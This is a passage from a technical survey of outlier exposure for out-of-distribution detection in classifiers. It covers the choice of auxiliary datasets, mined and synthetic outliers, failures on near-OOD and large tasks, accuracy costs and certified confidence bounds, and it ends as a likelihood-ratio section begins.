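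Two other results better separate the effect of the auxiliary data's size from that of its variety. Exposing a CIFAR-100 classifier to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images but only ten classes, hardly improved its out-of-distribution detection. Outlier exposure with 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images worked almost as well as with the full collection. With 50,000 images in each case, the more varied set was far more useful.

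In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues made artificial outliers by adding noise to training images. These worked poorly because the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the images that Lee and colleagues generated with a generative adversarial network (GAN). On CIFAR-10, FPR95 rose from 32.3% without outliers to 37.3% with the GAN's images, although AUROC improved slightly, from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the GAN-trained classifier on real images reduced FPR95 to 11.8%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the GAN, because Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings and one network for all test sets, while Lee and colleagues tuned on each test set. Such tuning isn't possible in practice, so 37.3% is closer to what a user would have got.

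### Outliers that give themselves away

Even a large, varied collection of real text can lead a model to learn the wrong cue. Penn Treebank, the corpus used in the language-model experiments, is in lower case, while Wikipedia text has capital letters and many symbols that Penn Treebank lacks. With Wikipedia text as its outliers, a character-level model could reduce its outlier loss almost to the minimum by becoming uncertain whenever a capital letter appears, but it would learn nothing about unfamiliar text in lower case.

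Hendrycks and colleagues converted the Wikipedia text to lower case and deleted characters that do not occur in Penn Treebank. For the text classifiers, they split the articles into sentences and removed the low-quality ones. They report that such preprocessing improved detection significantly, but give no figures for training without it. The source of the text mattered much less, since Project Gutenberg books worked about as well as Wikipedia for the film-review classifier.

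Images have similar giveaways, such as borders, compression marks and blur. Hendrycks and colleagues did not use 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers for Tiny ImageNet or Places365 because the resolution of its 32 × 32 pixel images is too low. Enlarging them to match the task images would blur them all, and a classifier could learn to be unsure whenever an image is blurred.

### 80 Million Tiny Images and its replacements

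The image collection that supplied the outliers for the original CIFAR results is no longer available. Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman built it by automatically downloading images for tens of thousands of English nouns. In 2020, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that its labels included slurs and that some images were offensive. The creators judged the images too small and too numerous to check by hand, so they withdrew the collection and asked researchers to delete their copies.

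The usual substitute in CIFAR experiments is 300K Random Images, a filtered subset of 300,000 images that Hendrycks released. Since 50,000 images had been nearly enough, its smaller size should make little difference. OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark that Wan and colleagues followed, takes its auxiliary outliers from ImageNet instead. Results from different collections are still not strictly comparable, and some later work kept using the withdrawn one, including *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) in its CIFAR-10 experiments.

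### Mining hard outliers and mixing them with task data

Most images in a large random collection are easy to distinguish from the task data, and they contribute little to training once the classifier is unsure about them. *ATOM* (2020) proposes outlier mining, which selects the outliers closest to the current boundary between task data and outliers. In its toy example, the task data form a few round clusters, and the outliers are spread evenly over the space around them. A random draw consists mostly of distant points, so the learned boundary can lie well outside the clusters. Mining selects points just outside the clusters, which moves the boundary closer to the task data. ATOM also alters the outliers adversarially during training to prevent small deliberate changes to an OOD input from moving it across the boundary.

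The boundary used to identify hard outliers is uncertain, especially early in training. *POEM* (2022) addresses this with posterior sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over possible boundaries, draws one, picks outliers near it, and updates the distribution after training on them. Repeated draws explore different parts of the pool, whereas plain mining might keep returning to the same region. The paper reports better detection than competing methods and attributes the improvement to a more compact boundary around the task data.

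A set of mined hard outliers should also include some randomly drawn ones, because a deployed detector will receive both easy and hard outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest test sets but got slightly worse on noise and other images without plausible local detail.

*Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021), or MixOE, makes hard outliers by blending a task image with an auxiliary outlier and mixing their targets in the same proportion. With ten classes, a blend of 70% task image and 30% outlier has a target of 0.73 for the correct class and 0.03 for each of the others. This trains the classifier to lose confidence gradually as an image moves away from the task data. The method is meant for fine-grained tasks, such as telling aircraft models apart, where a new class may differ from a known one only in small details. In the paper's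 tests on such tasks, it was the only method that consistently improved on MSP against both similar and dissimilar outliers. It also raised classification accuracy by 0.9 points on average.

The advantage did not carry over to every later test. In *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, Regmi (2026) measured FPR95 for a classifier of car models: 58.2% with MSP alone, 60.3% with ordinary outlier exposure and 42.0% with MixOE. On CIFAR-100, however, FPR95 was higher with MixOE (68.8%) than with MSP alone (57.5%).

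### Synthesising outliers

A designer may have no suitable pool, or no practical way to remove the task classes from one. *VOS* (2022), short for virtual outlier synthesis, cites both problems as reasons to make outliers without outside data. It makes them from the network's internal features instead of from images. For each class, VOS estimates the distribution of the training images' features, then samples points where this distribution has low likelihood. An added loss trains the network to separate these points from real features by their energy. On object detectors, which locate and label things in a picture, VOS reduced FPR95 by up to 9.36% compared with the previous best method, according to *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the VOS work.

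On image classification, later results are weaker. Gao, He and Pu (2024), in *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion*, and Regmi both tested VOS with CIFAR classifiers. Because VOS trains the network's energy, the useful comparison is with the energy score on an ordinarily trained classifier:

| FPR95 | Ordinary training, energy score | VOS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues | 23.2% | 22.2% |
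| CIFAR-10, Regmi | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-100, Gao and colleagues | 55.8% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-100, Regmi | 54.8% | 53.3% |

VOS gained between 0.7 and 1.5 points in three comparisons and lost 4.5 in the fourth, where classification accuracy also fell from 76.2% to 74.0%. NPOS, a related method that picks points by their distance to neighbouring features, had an FPR95 on CIFAR-100 of 91.8% in Gao and colleagues' test and 52.1% in Regmi's. The test sets differed too little to explain the 40-point gap, so NPOS's performance probably depends heavily on implementation and settings.

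Generated images have worked better as outliers since 2018. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) generated about 10,000 distorted images with BigGAN, a more powerful GAN trained only on the task data, by giving it random numbers with a wider spread than those used in training. Ordinary outlier exposure on these images lowered FPR95 with MSP from 33.1% to 21.2% on CIFAR-10.

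Their own method first changes each outlier $x$ so that the current classifier finds it more familiar:

$$\hat{x}=x-\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x E(x))$$

The step moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the energy $E$. The classifier then trains on $\hat{x}$ with the usual uniform target. As a control, Botschen and colleagues also trained on outliers with random noise added. With energy as the score, the FPR95 values were:

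| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 43.7% | 47.5% |
| Generated outliers | 28.9% | 42.4% |
| Generated outliers with random noise | 16.3% | 31.2% |
| Generated outliers with adversarial change | 16.0% | 24.7% |

Random noise produced nearly all of the gain over plain generated outliers on CIFAR-10 and almost two thirds of it on CIFAR-100. Two of the eight test sets are pure noise, which may favour any training that puts noise-like patterns into the outliers. Botschen and colleagues did not try the method on real outliers.

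Regmi's method, ASCOOD, makes outliers from the training images themselves. It computes the gradient $G$ of the correct class's logit with respect to the pixels, keeps only the largest values if necessary, and adds a large multiple of them to the image:

$$x'=x+\alpha G$$

The gradient is largest on the pixels that the classifier uses to recognise the object. A large enough $\alpha$ therefore destroys the object and leaves most of the background intact, while the logit for the original class goes up. Training then teaches the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on images that have the right background, no recognisable object and a high logit for the class. Regmi recomputes the gradient from the current network during training, which may be why the classifier does not memorise the pattern the way it did with the noisy images of 2018.

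The method suits tasks in which background and class are correlated. In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land, so a classifier can mistake an image of an empty lake for one of a bird. ASCOOD had an FPR95 of 11.4% on such images, compared with 33.3% for outlier exposure with car photographs and 60.4% for MSP alone.

The direction of the change matters. For the car classifier, adding the gradient gave an FPR95 of 40.8%. Subtracting it, which destroys the object but lowers the logit, gave 60.2%, slightly worse than MSP without any outliers. ASCOOD also rescales the network's features to a fixed spread to curb overconfidence, and without this rescaling, adding the gradient gave 54.9%. Most of the improvement on cars therefore depended on combining the outliers with the rescaling.

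### Pools that contain task data

A deployed classifier constantly receives unlabelled inputs, including the kind of outliers its detector should catch. Most of these inputs are usually ordinary task data, so standard outlier exposure on the mixture would train the classifier to be unsure about inputs it should handle.

*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022) proposes a method called WOODS for such data. It describes the deployment data as a mixture,

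$$P_{\text{wild}}=(1-\pi)P_{\text{in}}+\pi P_{\text{out}},$$

where $\pi$ is the unknown share of outliers. WOODS trains the detector to accept as few of the mixed inputs as possible, subject to two limits measured on clean labelled data: the detector may wrongly flag only a small share of task inputs, and the classifier must stay accurate. Rejecting the task data in the mixture would break the first limit, because the labelled task data looks the same. The detector can therefore make real progress only by rejecting the outliers.

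Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, the share of outliers $\pi$ is 10%, and the limit on false alarms is 5%. The best detector flags all 1,000 outliers and at most about 450 of the 9,000 task inputs. If $\pi$ is 1%, there are 100 outliers, far fewer than the 495 task inputs the detector may flag, so the outliers have less influence on training. In the paper's experiments, the performance of WOODS declined less than that of the other methods as $\pi$ fell. The paper's main results use test outliers from the same distribution as those in the mixture. This is reasonable for a detector that will keep receiving the same kinds of input, but it is easier than detecting outliers of an unknown kind.

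The limits also make WOODS harder to train. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which applied WOODS to classifying plant diseases, found it considerably more sensitive to its settings than earlier methods. Training it stably required carefully tuning how quickly the penalties for breaking the limits grow and how large they may become.

*C-WOE* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual outlier exposure approach but reweights the auxiliary pool. It uses clustering to give high weights to inputs that are probably outliers and low weights to those that are probably task data, and it updates the weights during training. A task image in the pool still has the wrong target, but it has little effect if its weight is near zero. Lan and colleagues report better results than existing methods on real and simulated data. The method has to tell the two groups apart during training, so outliers that closely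 resemble the task data are the most likely to get the wrong weight.

### Training with few outliers

Liznerski and colleagues studied how few outliers are enough for anomaly detection, in which the training data is a single "normal" class and the detector must reject everything else. They trained an ordinary binary classifier to separate one ImageNet class from random images of other classes. On a set of 30 ImageNet classes, the best earlier method had an AUROC of 91.6%. The classifier beat that with about 256 random outliers and reached 97.7% with the full outlier collection.

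Hypersphere classification worked better than a two-way classifier when there were fewer than about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 or fewer than about 32 on ImageNet. Its loss trains the network to place normal images near the origin of its output space and outliers far from it. The estimated probability that $x$ is normal is $e^{-\|\phi(x)\|^2}$, where $\phi(x)$ is the network's output, so an output at distance 0.5 from the origin has a probability of 0.78, and one at distance 2 has 0.02. Even without outliers, this loss pulls the normal data into a compact region, whereas a two-way classifier can learn where the normal class ends only from the outliers.

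With a single outlier, detection performance depends heavily on which image is chosen. Liznerski and colleagues searched for the best and worst single images for ten ImageNet classes. The two-way classifier averaged 75.5% AUROC with the best images and 26.3% with the worst, while hypersphere classification reached 79.3% with its best images. The search used the test results, so a designer could not repeat it in practice. Images with colours similar to the normal class appeared more often among the worst choices, which is a reason not to mine for hard outliers when only a handful are available.

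Small sets of outliers work less well for the usual OOD task, in which the normal data contains many classes. When Liznerski and colleagues treated all classes but one as normal, the detectors needed more outliers to perform well. Random photographs were also of little use as outliers for finding manufacturing defects, such as damaged screws. Adding more made little difference, and the two methods reached AUROCs of only about 66% and 70%, compared with about 99% for a specialised method.

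Pretraining on a large collection can reduce the need for outliers. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k to separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. AUROC was 96% without outliers, 98.7% with one image from each of the ten outlier classes and 99.46% with ten from each. These images came from the same classes used in the test, so the result applies when a designer knows which outliers to expect, such as a competitor's similar products, and is only weak evidence about unknown outliers.

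Liznerski and colleagues obtained comparable results with CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP reached an AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 when given only the name of the normal class, and fine-tuning with outliers raised this to 99.6%. Outliers helped much more on handwritten digits, raising the AUROC from 59.0% to 96.0%. They caution that a pretraining collection may already contain the kinds of images later used as anomalies.

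In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested a detector for text with zero to 10,000 auxiliary outliers. They point out that a large and varied set may not exist, for instance when translating from a language with few speakers. Their detector uses the representations that a frozen language model computes for each token. Earlier detectors averaged these over the text, which can hide an unusual combination of tokens. AP-OOD learns which tokens to emphasise when summarising a text, then measures the distance between that summary and the same summary of the training texts. It learns from the auxiliary outliers through a loss of the same form as the one in hypersphere classification.

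With a model that summarises BBC news articles, AP-OOD had an average FPR95 of 4.7% without auxiliary outliers, compared with 27.8% for the best alternative. Adding web text as auxiliary outliers improved AUROC further, and larger sets improved it more. At every set size, AP-OOD outperformed the three other methods that use outliers. Hofmann and colleagues still describe the choice of outliers as crucial, because a set unlike the inputs encountered in deployment can put the boundary in the wrong place.

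### A checklist for assembling a set

1. Write down what counts as task data, then remove it from the pool. Deleting exact copies is not enough if the pool contains other pictures of the same classes.
2. Put both groups through the same processing: resolution, compression and colour for images, or letter case, character set and length for text. Then train a small model on these surface properties alone. If it can separate the two groups, the main classifier can use the same shortcut.
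3. Prefer more kinds of outlier to more examples of each kind. For small images, about 50,000 varied examples are a sensible start.
4. Choose material from the right domain. A factory inspection system needs industrial images, and if none exist, synthetic defects are a better bet than holiday photographs.
5. If the pool comes from deployment, label a few hundred inputs to estimate how much of it is task data. Use a method built for mixtures unless that share is negligible.
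6. Try random outliers first. Add mined, mixed or synthetic ones only if they improve detection on separate validation outliers, and keep some random ones in every batch.
7. With fewer than about 32 outliers, try a loss that also keeps the task data compact, and repeat the training with different draws to see how much the result depends on them.
8. Keep the test outliers out of all these steps, including the choice of pool.
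9. Record the source, version and filtering of the set, so that others can rebuild it or replace it if its publisher withdraws it.

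## Where outlier exposure fails and how the failure shows

Outlier exposure can fail even with a well-chosen outlier set, and summary figures often hide these failures. A detector's average performance can improve a great deal while it still misses the out-of-distribution inputs it is most likely to receive.

### New classes that resemble the known ones

Outlier exposure often helps least when OOD inputs come from classes similar to the known ones. Hendrycks and colleagues list results for each test set in an appendix, and two of the near-OOD rows barely change:

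| Classifier | Test outliers | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.5% | 28.0% | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 62.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Places365 | Places69 | 87.3% | 87.5% | 61.5% | 63.1% |
| Places365 | ImageNet | 86.3% | 65.3% | 63.0% | 86.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Other ImageNet classes | 67.3% | 11.6% | 72.8% | 97.9% |

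Outlier exposure lowered the CIFAR-100 classifier's AUPR from 34.3% to 32.6%. Places69 contains photographs of 69 types of scene that Places365 lacks. To catch 95% of them, the exposed detector must also flag 87.5% of in-distribution photographs, which makes it useless at that threshold.

The averages for the same two classifiers are much better. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 fell from 62.7% to 38.5%, but three of the eight test sets are noise or computer-generated blobs, and these account for 57% of the improvement. On the other five, the average fell only from 70.0% to 53.3%. The Places365 average of 28.2% includes three test sets (blobs, icons and house numbers) on which FPR95 is 0.1% or lower. In use, a scene classifier will receive unfamiliar scenes far more often than icons, so the 87.5% for unfamiliar scenes is the better guide to its performance.

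The likely cause on Places365 is that the auxiliary outliers came from ImageNet-22K, which mostly shows objects. A classifier can reduce its outlier loss by lowering its confidence on photographs dominated by one object, but unfamiliar types of scene lack that cue. On CIFAR-100, the known classes include buses, pickup trucks and wolves. Lowering the classifier's confidence on a CIFAR-10 truck or dog would also tend to lower it on these classes, which would raise the ordinary training loss.

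The Tiny ImageNet result seems to contradict this, since its test outliers are also new classes from the same collection as the task data. But its auxiliary outliers came from ImageNet too, so the classifier had trained on outliers very similar to the test outliers, although the classes differed.

Reporting results on near-OOD test sets separately exposes the failure. At least one of these sets should contain the new classes the system is most likely to encounter. If outlier exposure does not lower FPR95 on that set, harder auxiliary outliers may help.

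### Large and fine-grained tasks

In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) tested outlier exposure on benchmarks for both open-set recognition and OOD detection. Open-set recognition is the task of detecting new classes, and its benchmarks usually involve training a classifier on some of a dataset's classes and testing it on the rest. In OOD detection benchmarks, the test outliers usually come from other datasets.

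On small images, outlier exposure was the best method overall. These are AUROCs for a ResNet-18 with MSP as the score, averaged over five runs:

| Known classes | Test outliers | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of CIFAR-10 | Six other datasets | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| Six from CIFAR-10 | The other four | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Four from CIFAR-10 | 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 90.2% | 98.7% |
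| Some of Tiny ImageNet | The remaining classes | 79.8% | 78.7% |

The last row was an early sign of trouble. Wang and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet and on three fine-grained datasets of birds, cars and aircraft. The "hard" test sets contain the new classes that most resemble the known ones. They tried two collections of auxiliary outliers, the Places scene photographs and YFCC15M, a set of 15 million photographs from Flickr. With the largest logit as the score, the AUROCs were:

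| Test | Ordinary training | Exposure to Places | Exposure to YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes, easy | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| New ImageNet classes, hard | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| New bird species, hard | 79.3% | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| New car models, hard | 82.2% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| New aircraft models, hard | 82.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |
| Corrupted ImageNet images | 67.9% | 61.8% | 64.1% |
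| ImageNet classes in other styles | 86.7% | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| Average of all ten tests | 82.7% | 79.1% | 74.0% |

The last row also includes the easy tests for birds, cars and aircraft. Its values for the exposed classifiers come from the individual results, because the paper's printed averages, 78.9% and 71.5%, do not match those results.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, outlier exposure did worse on fine-grained classes and covariate shift, but exposure to Places slightly improved the detection of new ImageNet classes, the largest task. These results support a narrower conclusion than their claim that outlier exposure struggles at scale. The lower AUROC under covariate shift may not be a fault, since a user might not want the detector to flag a slightly blurred photograph of a known class.

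Their explanation is that the auxiliary outliers in the small benchmarks overlap with the test outliers. They measured this overlap using distances between the network's features. ImageNet already covers a thousand classes, so a collection that represents everything else is much harder to find. Scene photographs also contain little that could train a network to detect an unfamiliar aircraft model. YFCC15M may have done worse because it contains birds, cars and aircraft, which would train the classifier to give low confidence to the kinds of images it is meant to classify.

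Results from Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show a similar reversal. They compared outlier exposure with Mahalanobis++, which needs no outliers and no retraining. It measures how far an input's features lie from those of the known classes, after scaling every feature vector to the same length. FPR95 here counts in-distribution inputs as the positives:

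| Method | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | ImageNet, FPR95 | ImageNet, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 52.2% | 90.6% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Mahalanobis++, no outliers | 19.6% | 95.9% | 49.5% | 88.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 13.8% | 97.5% | 61.9% | 81.6% |
| RecOE | 4.4% | 98.7% | 36.3% | 91.1% |

Outlier exposure beat Mahalanobis++ on CIFAR-10 and lost to it on ImageNet. A designer with a large task should therefore compare a classifier trained with outlier exposure against a good detection score on the original network before committing to the extra training.

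### RecOE: using the outliers to shape features

RecOE, proposed by Shen and colleagues, still trains on auxiliary outliers but doesn't train the network to assign them uniform probabilities. It uses the network's features, the vector that the last layer turns into logits. RecOE learns two subspaces, each a limited set of directions in feature space, to describe how the features of the task data and those of the auxiliary outliers vary, with one subspace for each dataset.

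The method scales each feature vector to length one and subtracts the average of the group in question, which gives $\hat z_j$. The reconstruction error is the part of this vector that the subspace cannot represent:

$$E_j(x)=\|\hat z_j-U_jU_j^\top\hat z_j\|^2,\qquad j\in\{\text{in},\text{aux}\}$$

The columns of $U_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors, 64 for CIFAR-10 and 512 for ImageNet. The score is $E_{\text{in}}(x)-E_{\text{aux}}(x)$, which is higher for more unusual inputs. Suppose the task subspace is the horizontal axis of a plane, the outlier subspace is the vertical axis, and both averages are zero. A feature vector (0.6, 0.8) has $E_{\text{in}}=0.64$ and $E_{\text{aux}}=0.36$. Its score is +0.28, so it looks more like an outlier.

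Training adds three terms to the usual classification loss. The first lowers each group's error in its own subspace, and the second raises its error in the other group's subspace up to a margin. The third keeps the two subspaces from sharing directions. On CIFAR-10, removing the second term raised FPR95 from 4.4% to 29.2%, while removing the third raised it only to 4.8%. On ImageNet, the margin is 5, but the error cannot exceed 4 with vectors scaled in this way, so the second term stays active throughout training.

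RecOE also did worse on textures than its ImageNet average suggests. Its FPR95 was 7.9% on iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals but 55.1% on textures, where Mahalanobis++ had 5.7%. On a separate set of near-OOD tests, RecOE's FPR95 was 41.2%, compared with 63.3% for the best competing method. RecOE's auxiliary outliers came from ImageNet-21K, a common source of near-OOD test classes for ImageNet, so some of this gain may again come from similarity between the training and test outliers.

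Shen and colleagues also tested RecOE with task data and outliers from the same source, using 100 ImageNet classes as the task and 800 others as auxiliary outliers. RecOE had a better FPR95 than ordinary outlier exposure (63.6% versus 69.2%) but a worse AUROC (80.78% versus 85.78%).

The two measures disagree because RecOE does better at the FPR95 threshold and worse at others. At that threshold, RecOE catches 36.4% of the outliers, compared with 30.8% for ordinary exposure. The figures also imply that the outliers RecOE misses are harder to catch by loosening the threshold, since they score higher than a random task input about 71% of the time, compared with about 80% for ordinary exposure. RecOE is therefore the better choice for a system that can tolerate few false alarms, while ordinary exposure may suit one that sends a larger share of its inputs to a person for checking.

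### Learning the source instead of the content

A detector can do well on a benchmark by recognising which dataset an image came from. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that outlier exposure encourages this, because its outliers usually come from a different dataset than the task data. The classifier can then rely on low-level differences between the datasets and ignore what the images show.

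Four kinds of test image reveal whether this has happened:

| Image | Correct response | Response of a detector that has learned the source |
|---|---|---|
| Known class, task source | Accept | Accept |
| Known class, other source | Accept | Flag |
| New class, task source | Flag | Accept |
| New class, other source | Flag | Flag |

Many benchmarks contain only the first and last kinds, on which the two detectors behave identically. In 2021, Yang, Wang and colleagues proposed semantically coherent benchmarks, which count an image as in-distribution if it shows a known class, whichever dataset it comes from. The training data includes labelled task images and an unlabelled pool that mixes known and new classes, as the deployment data for WOODS does.

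Earlier methods for these benchmarks cluster all the images in every epoch. If one known class makes up a large enough share of a cluster, they give its label to every unlabelled image in that cluster. They treat the remaining unlabelled images as outliers. Peng and colleagues object that the features are poor early in training, so this procedure makes many mistakes. The network then learns from those mistakes, which makes the next clustering worse.

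Their alternative, predictive sample assignment, sorts the pool into three groups by energy:

1. Train the network for a few warm-up epochs, then compute the energy of every labelled image.
2. Set two limits at fixed quantiles of these energies.
3. In each later epoch, give unlabelled images with energy below the lower limit the label of their most likely class. Use those above the upper limit as outliers and leave out everything in between.
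4. After this first training run, train again on the labelled data and the final selection.

Suppose the limits are −10 and −5. The method assigns an unlabelled image with an energy of −12 to the class the network predicts, treats one at −3 as an outlier, and leaves one at −7 out of training for that epoch. Another loss pulls images of the same class together in feature space and treats all selected outliers as one additional class.

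Peng and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on two semantically coherent benchmarks. The three-way split reduces doubtful labels, but it cannot correct a confident mistake. If the network gives a near-OOD image a low energy, such as −12, the method labels the image as a known class, and training on that label makes the mistake harder to undo. A designer who uses this method should check a sample of the low-energy group by hand.

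### The effect on classification accuracy

Hendrycks and colleagues called the effect of outlier exposure on accuracy negligible, since fine-tuning with it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.11 points. They had chosen $\lambda$ to keep the drop small, so other settings may lower accuracy more.

Later measurements found slightly larger losses. In Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy fell from 94.84% to 94.51%, or 33 more errors in 10,000 images. Among the later variants they tested, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 0.1. Wan and colleagues found a drop of 0.43 points when training from scratch.

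The outliers probably did not cause the apparent rise in ImageNet accuracy from 68.72% to 75.90%. The exposed network had four more epochs of training on labelled ImageNet images, while the original had no further training. The original's accuracy is also unusually low, since standard ResNet-50 weights usually reach about 76%. A fair comparison would fine-tune a second copy of the original for the same time without outliers.

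Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found a much larger drop in accuracy under covariate shift. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure, using ImageNet images (TIN-597) as the outliers. Both trained for 100 epochs, with an outlier weight of 0.5 and three random seeds. They then measured accuracy on images that show CIFAR-10 classes but look different: STL-10, CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and snow. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these sets by more than 10%. They report that accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell.

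STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 consist of ImageNet photographs, as do the outliers, so the classifier may have learned to assign low confidence to anything that looks like a shrunken ImageNet image. That could explain part of the drop on those two datasets, but not the drop on CIFAR-10-C, whose images are altered CIFAR-10 photographs. The experiment also counts errors on images that the detector would have flagged, so some of the lost accuracy would appear in practice as extra alarms.

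To judge how much outlier exposure reduces accuracy, a designer should therefore test the classifier on images with the changes expected in use, such as a new camera or poor light, as well as on the ordinary test set. If accuracy drops too much, the original classifier can keep making the class predictions while a copy trained with outlier exposure computes only the detection score. This leaves accuracy on accepted inputs largely intact, but it requires running two networks.

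### The objection that uncertainty is the wrong quantity

Li and colleagues use this experiment in a broader argument against detectors built from classifiers. They distinguish label uncertainty (which known class is correct) from OOD uncertainty (whether the input comes from the training distribution). MSP measures label uncertainty, but its users treat it as a measure of OOD uncertainty.

A classifier can be unsure about in-distribution images and confident about OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier should be unsure about their labels even though they are in-distribution. When Li and colleagues tested how well logit-based scores separated such photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 60%. ImageNet classifiers were also often confident about pictures of striped textures, which these scores detected barely better than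 guessing. Across 14 models and three OOD sets, MSP accepted 66.5% of OOD inputs on average when set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs.

These classifiers were trained without outlier exposure, so the results do not show how much exposure would help. Li and colleagues argue that it would not solve the problem, because the exposed classifier can still only answer with known classes, and because the features that separate the task data from one kind of outlier often fail on another. For one ImageNet network, they selected the 32 feature directions that were best for detecting a set of new ImageNet classes. Using only these directions improved detection of those classes but worsened it on textures and iNaturalist.

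In their own experiment, outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six semantic-shift test sets, as they acknowledge in their appendix. The exception was handwritten digits, which look very different from the natural images used as outliers.

The best reply to the first reason is that exposure changes what the classifier's uncertainty means. Suppose a certain kind of image appears in the loss with equal weight as a task image of one class and as an auxiliary outlier. With ten classes, the classifier minimises the loss by assigning 0.55 to that class and 0.05 to each of the others. Its uncertainty comes from the possibility that the image is an outlier, so it measures the quantity Li and colleagues ask for.

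Maximum softmax probability (MSP) can still confuse outliers with ambiguous task images, since a task image that shows both a car and a truck also gets a low MSP. The cross-entropy to the uniform distribution can separate the two cases, so outlier exposure with this score can address much of the objection about label uncertainty.

Outlier exposure does not address the second reason, because the loss does not constrain the classifier's output on inputs unlike both the task data and the auxiliary outliers. Li and colleagues demonstrate this using a classifier with outputs for two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and a third output for everything else. They trained the third output on cups and skyscrapers. It worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This is a harsh test, because a designer would normally use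 far more than two outlier classes. A larger collection makes such gaps rarer, but nobody can check that it covers every input the system will receive.

### Deliberately altered outliers and certified bounds

Small, deliberate changes to an outlier can make a classifier trained with outlier exposure confident about it again. Testing the classifier against known changes does not show that it will withstand others, so certified methods compute an upper limit on its confidence that holds for every change up to a chosen size.

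GOOD, which Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein introduced in 2020, obtains this limit with interval bound propagation. If each pixel value may change by at most $\epsilon$, it lies in a known interval, and each layer of the network turns intervals for its inputs into intervals for its outputs. For a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the output always lies in

$$w^\top x+b\;\pm\;\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

A unit with inputs of 0.2 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and no bias has a weighted sum of −0.1. If each input can change by up to $\epsilon=0.1$, the sum can range from −0.4 to 0.2. If the unit then replaces negative values with zero, the next layer receives an interval from 0 to 0.2. Repeating this through the network gives intervals for the logits, and therefore an upper limit on the highest probability. GOOD trains the network to lower this limit for auxiliary outliers.

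The limit is valid but often loose, because it is computed at each layer as if all the inputs could take their worst values at once. This looseness builds up through a deep network. GOOD therefore needs a network designed and trained to keep the intervals narrow, which makes training difficult and can reduce accuracy.

ProoD, which Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein proposed in 2021, avoids most of this cost by certifying only a small binary discriminator, trained to tell the task data from auxiliary outliers. An ordinary classifier supplies the class probabilities $p_c(y\mid x)$, and the two are combined as

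$$p(y\mid x)=p(\text{in}\mid x)\,p_c(y\mid x)+\frac{1-p(\text{in}\mid x)}{K}$$

If interval bounds show that no permitted change to an outlier can raise $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ above 0.1, then with ten classes the combined confidence cannot exceed 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19, even if the ordinary classifier is completely certain. That classifier can be of any design, so it keeps nearly all of its accuracy.

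The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the small discriminator. If it mistakes a near-OOD image for task data, the limit on confidence is close to 1 and gives no protection. Each certificate covers only one input and perturbations of it up to the chosen $\epsilon$, so it does not show that the detector will recognise a new kind of outlier. A designer who needs certification should report the share of test outliers with a useful confidence limit alongside the ordinary AUROC, separately for near and far OOD.

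## Building a likelihood-ratio detector

The likelihood-ratio method needs neither auxiliary outliers nor class labels. Ren and colleagues developed it to identify bacteria from short fragments of DNA, for instance when a doctor looks for the cause of a blood infection. Sequencing machines commonly read fragments of about 250 letters (A, C, G or T). A sample can contain DNA from unknown bacteria and from the patient's own cells. This is still a problem for recent classifiers of bacterial sequences such as *Taxonova*, which returns "genus X, species uncertain" when the evidence for a species is too weak.

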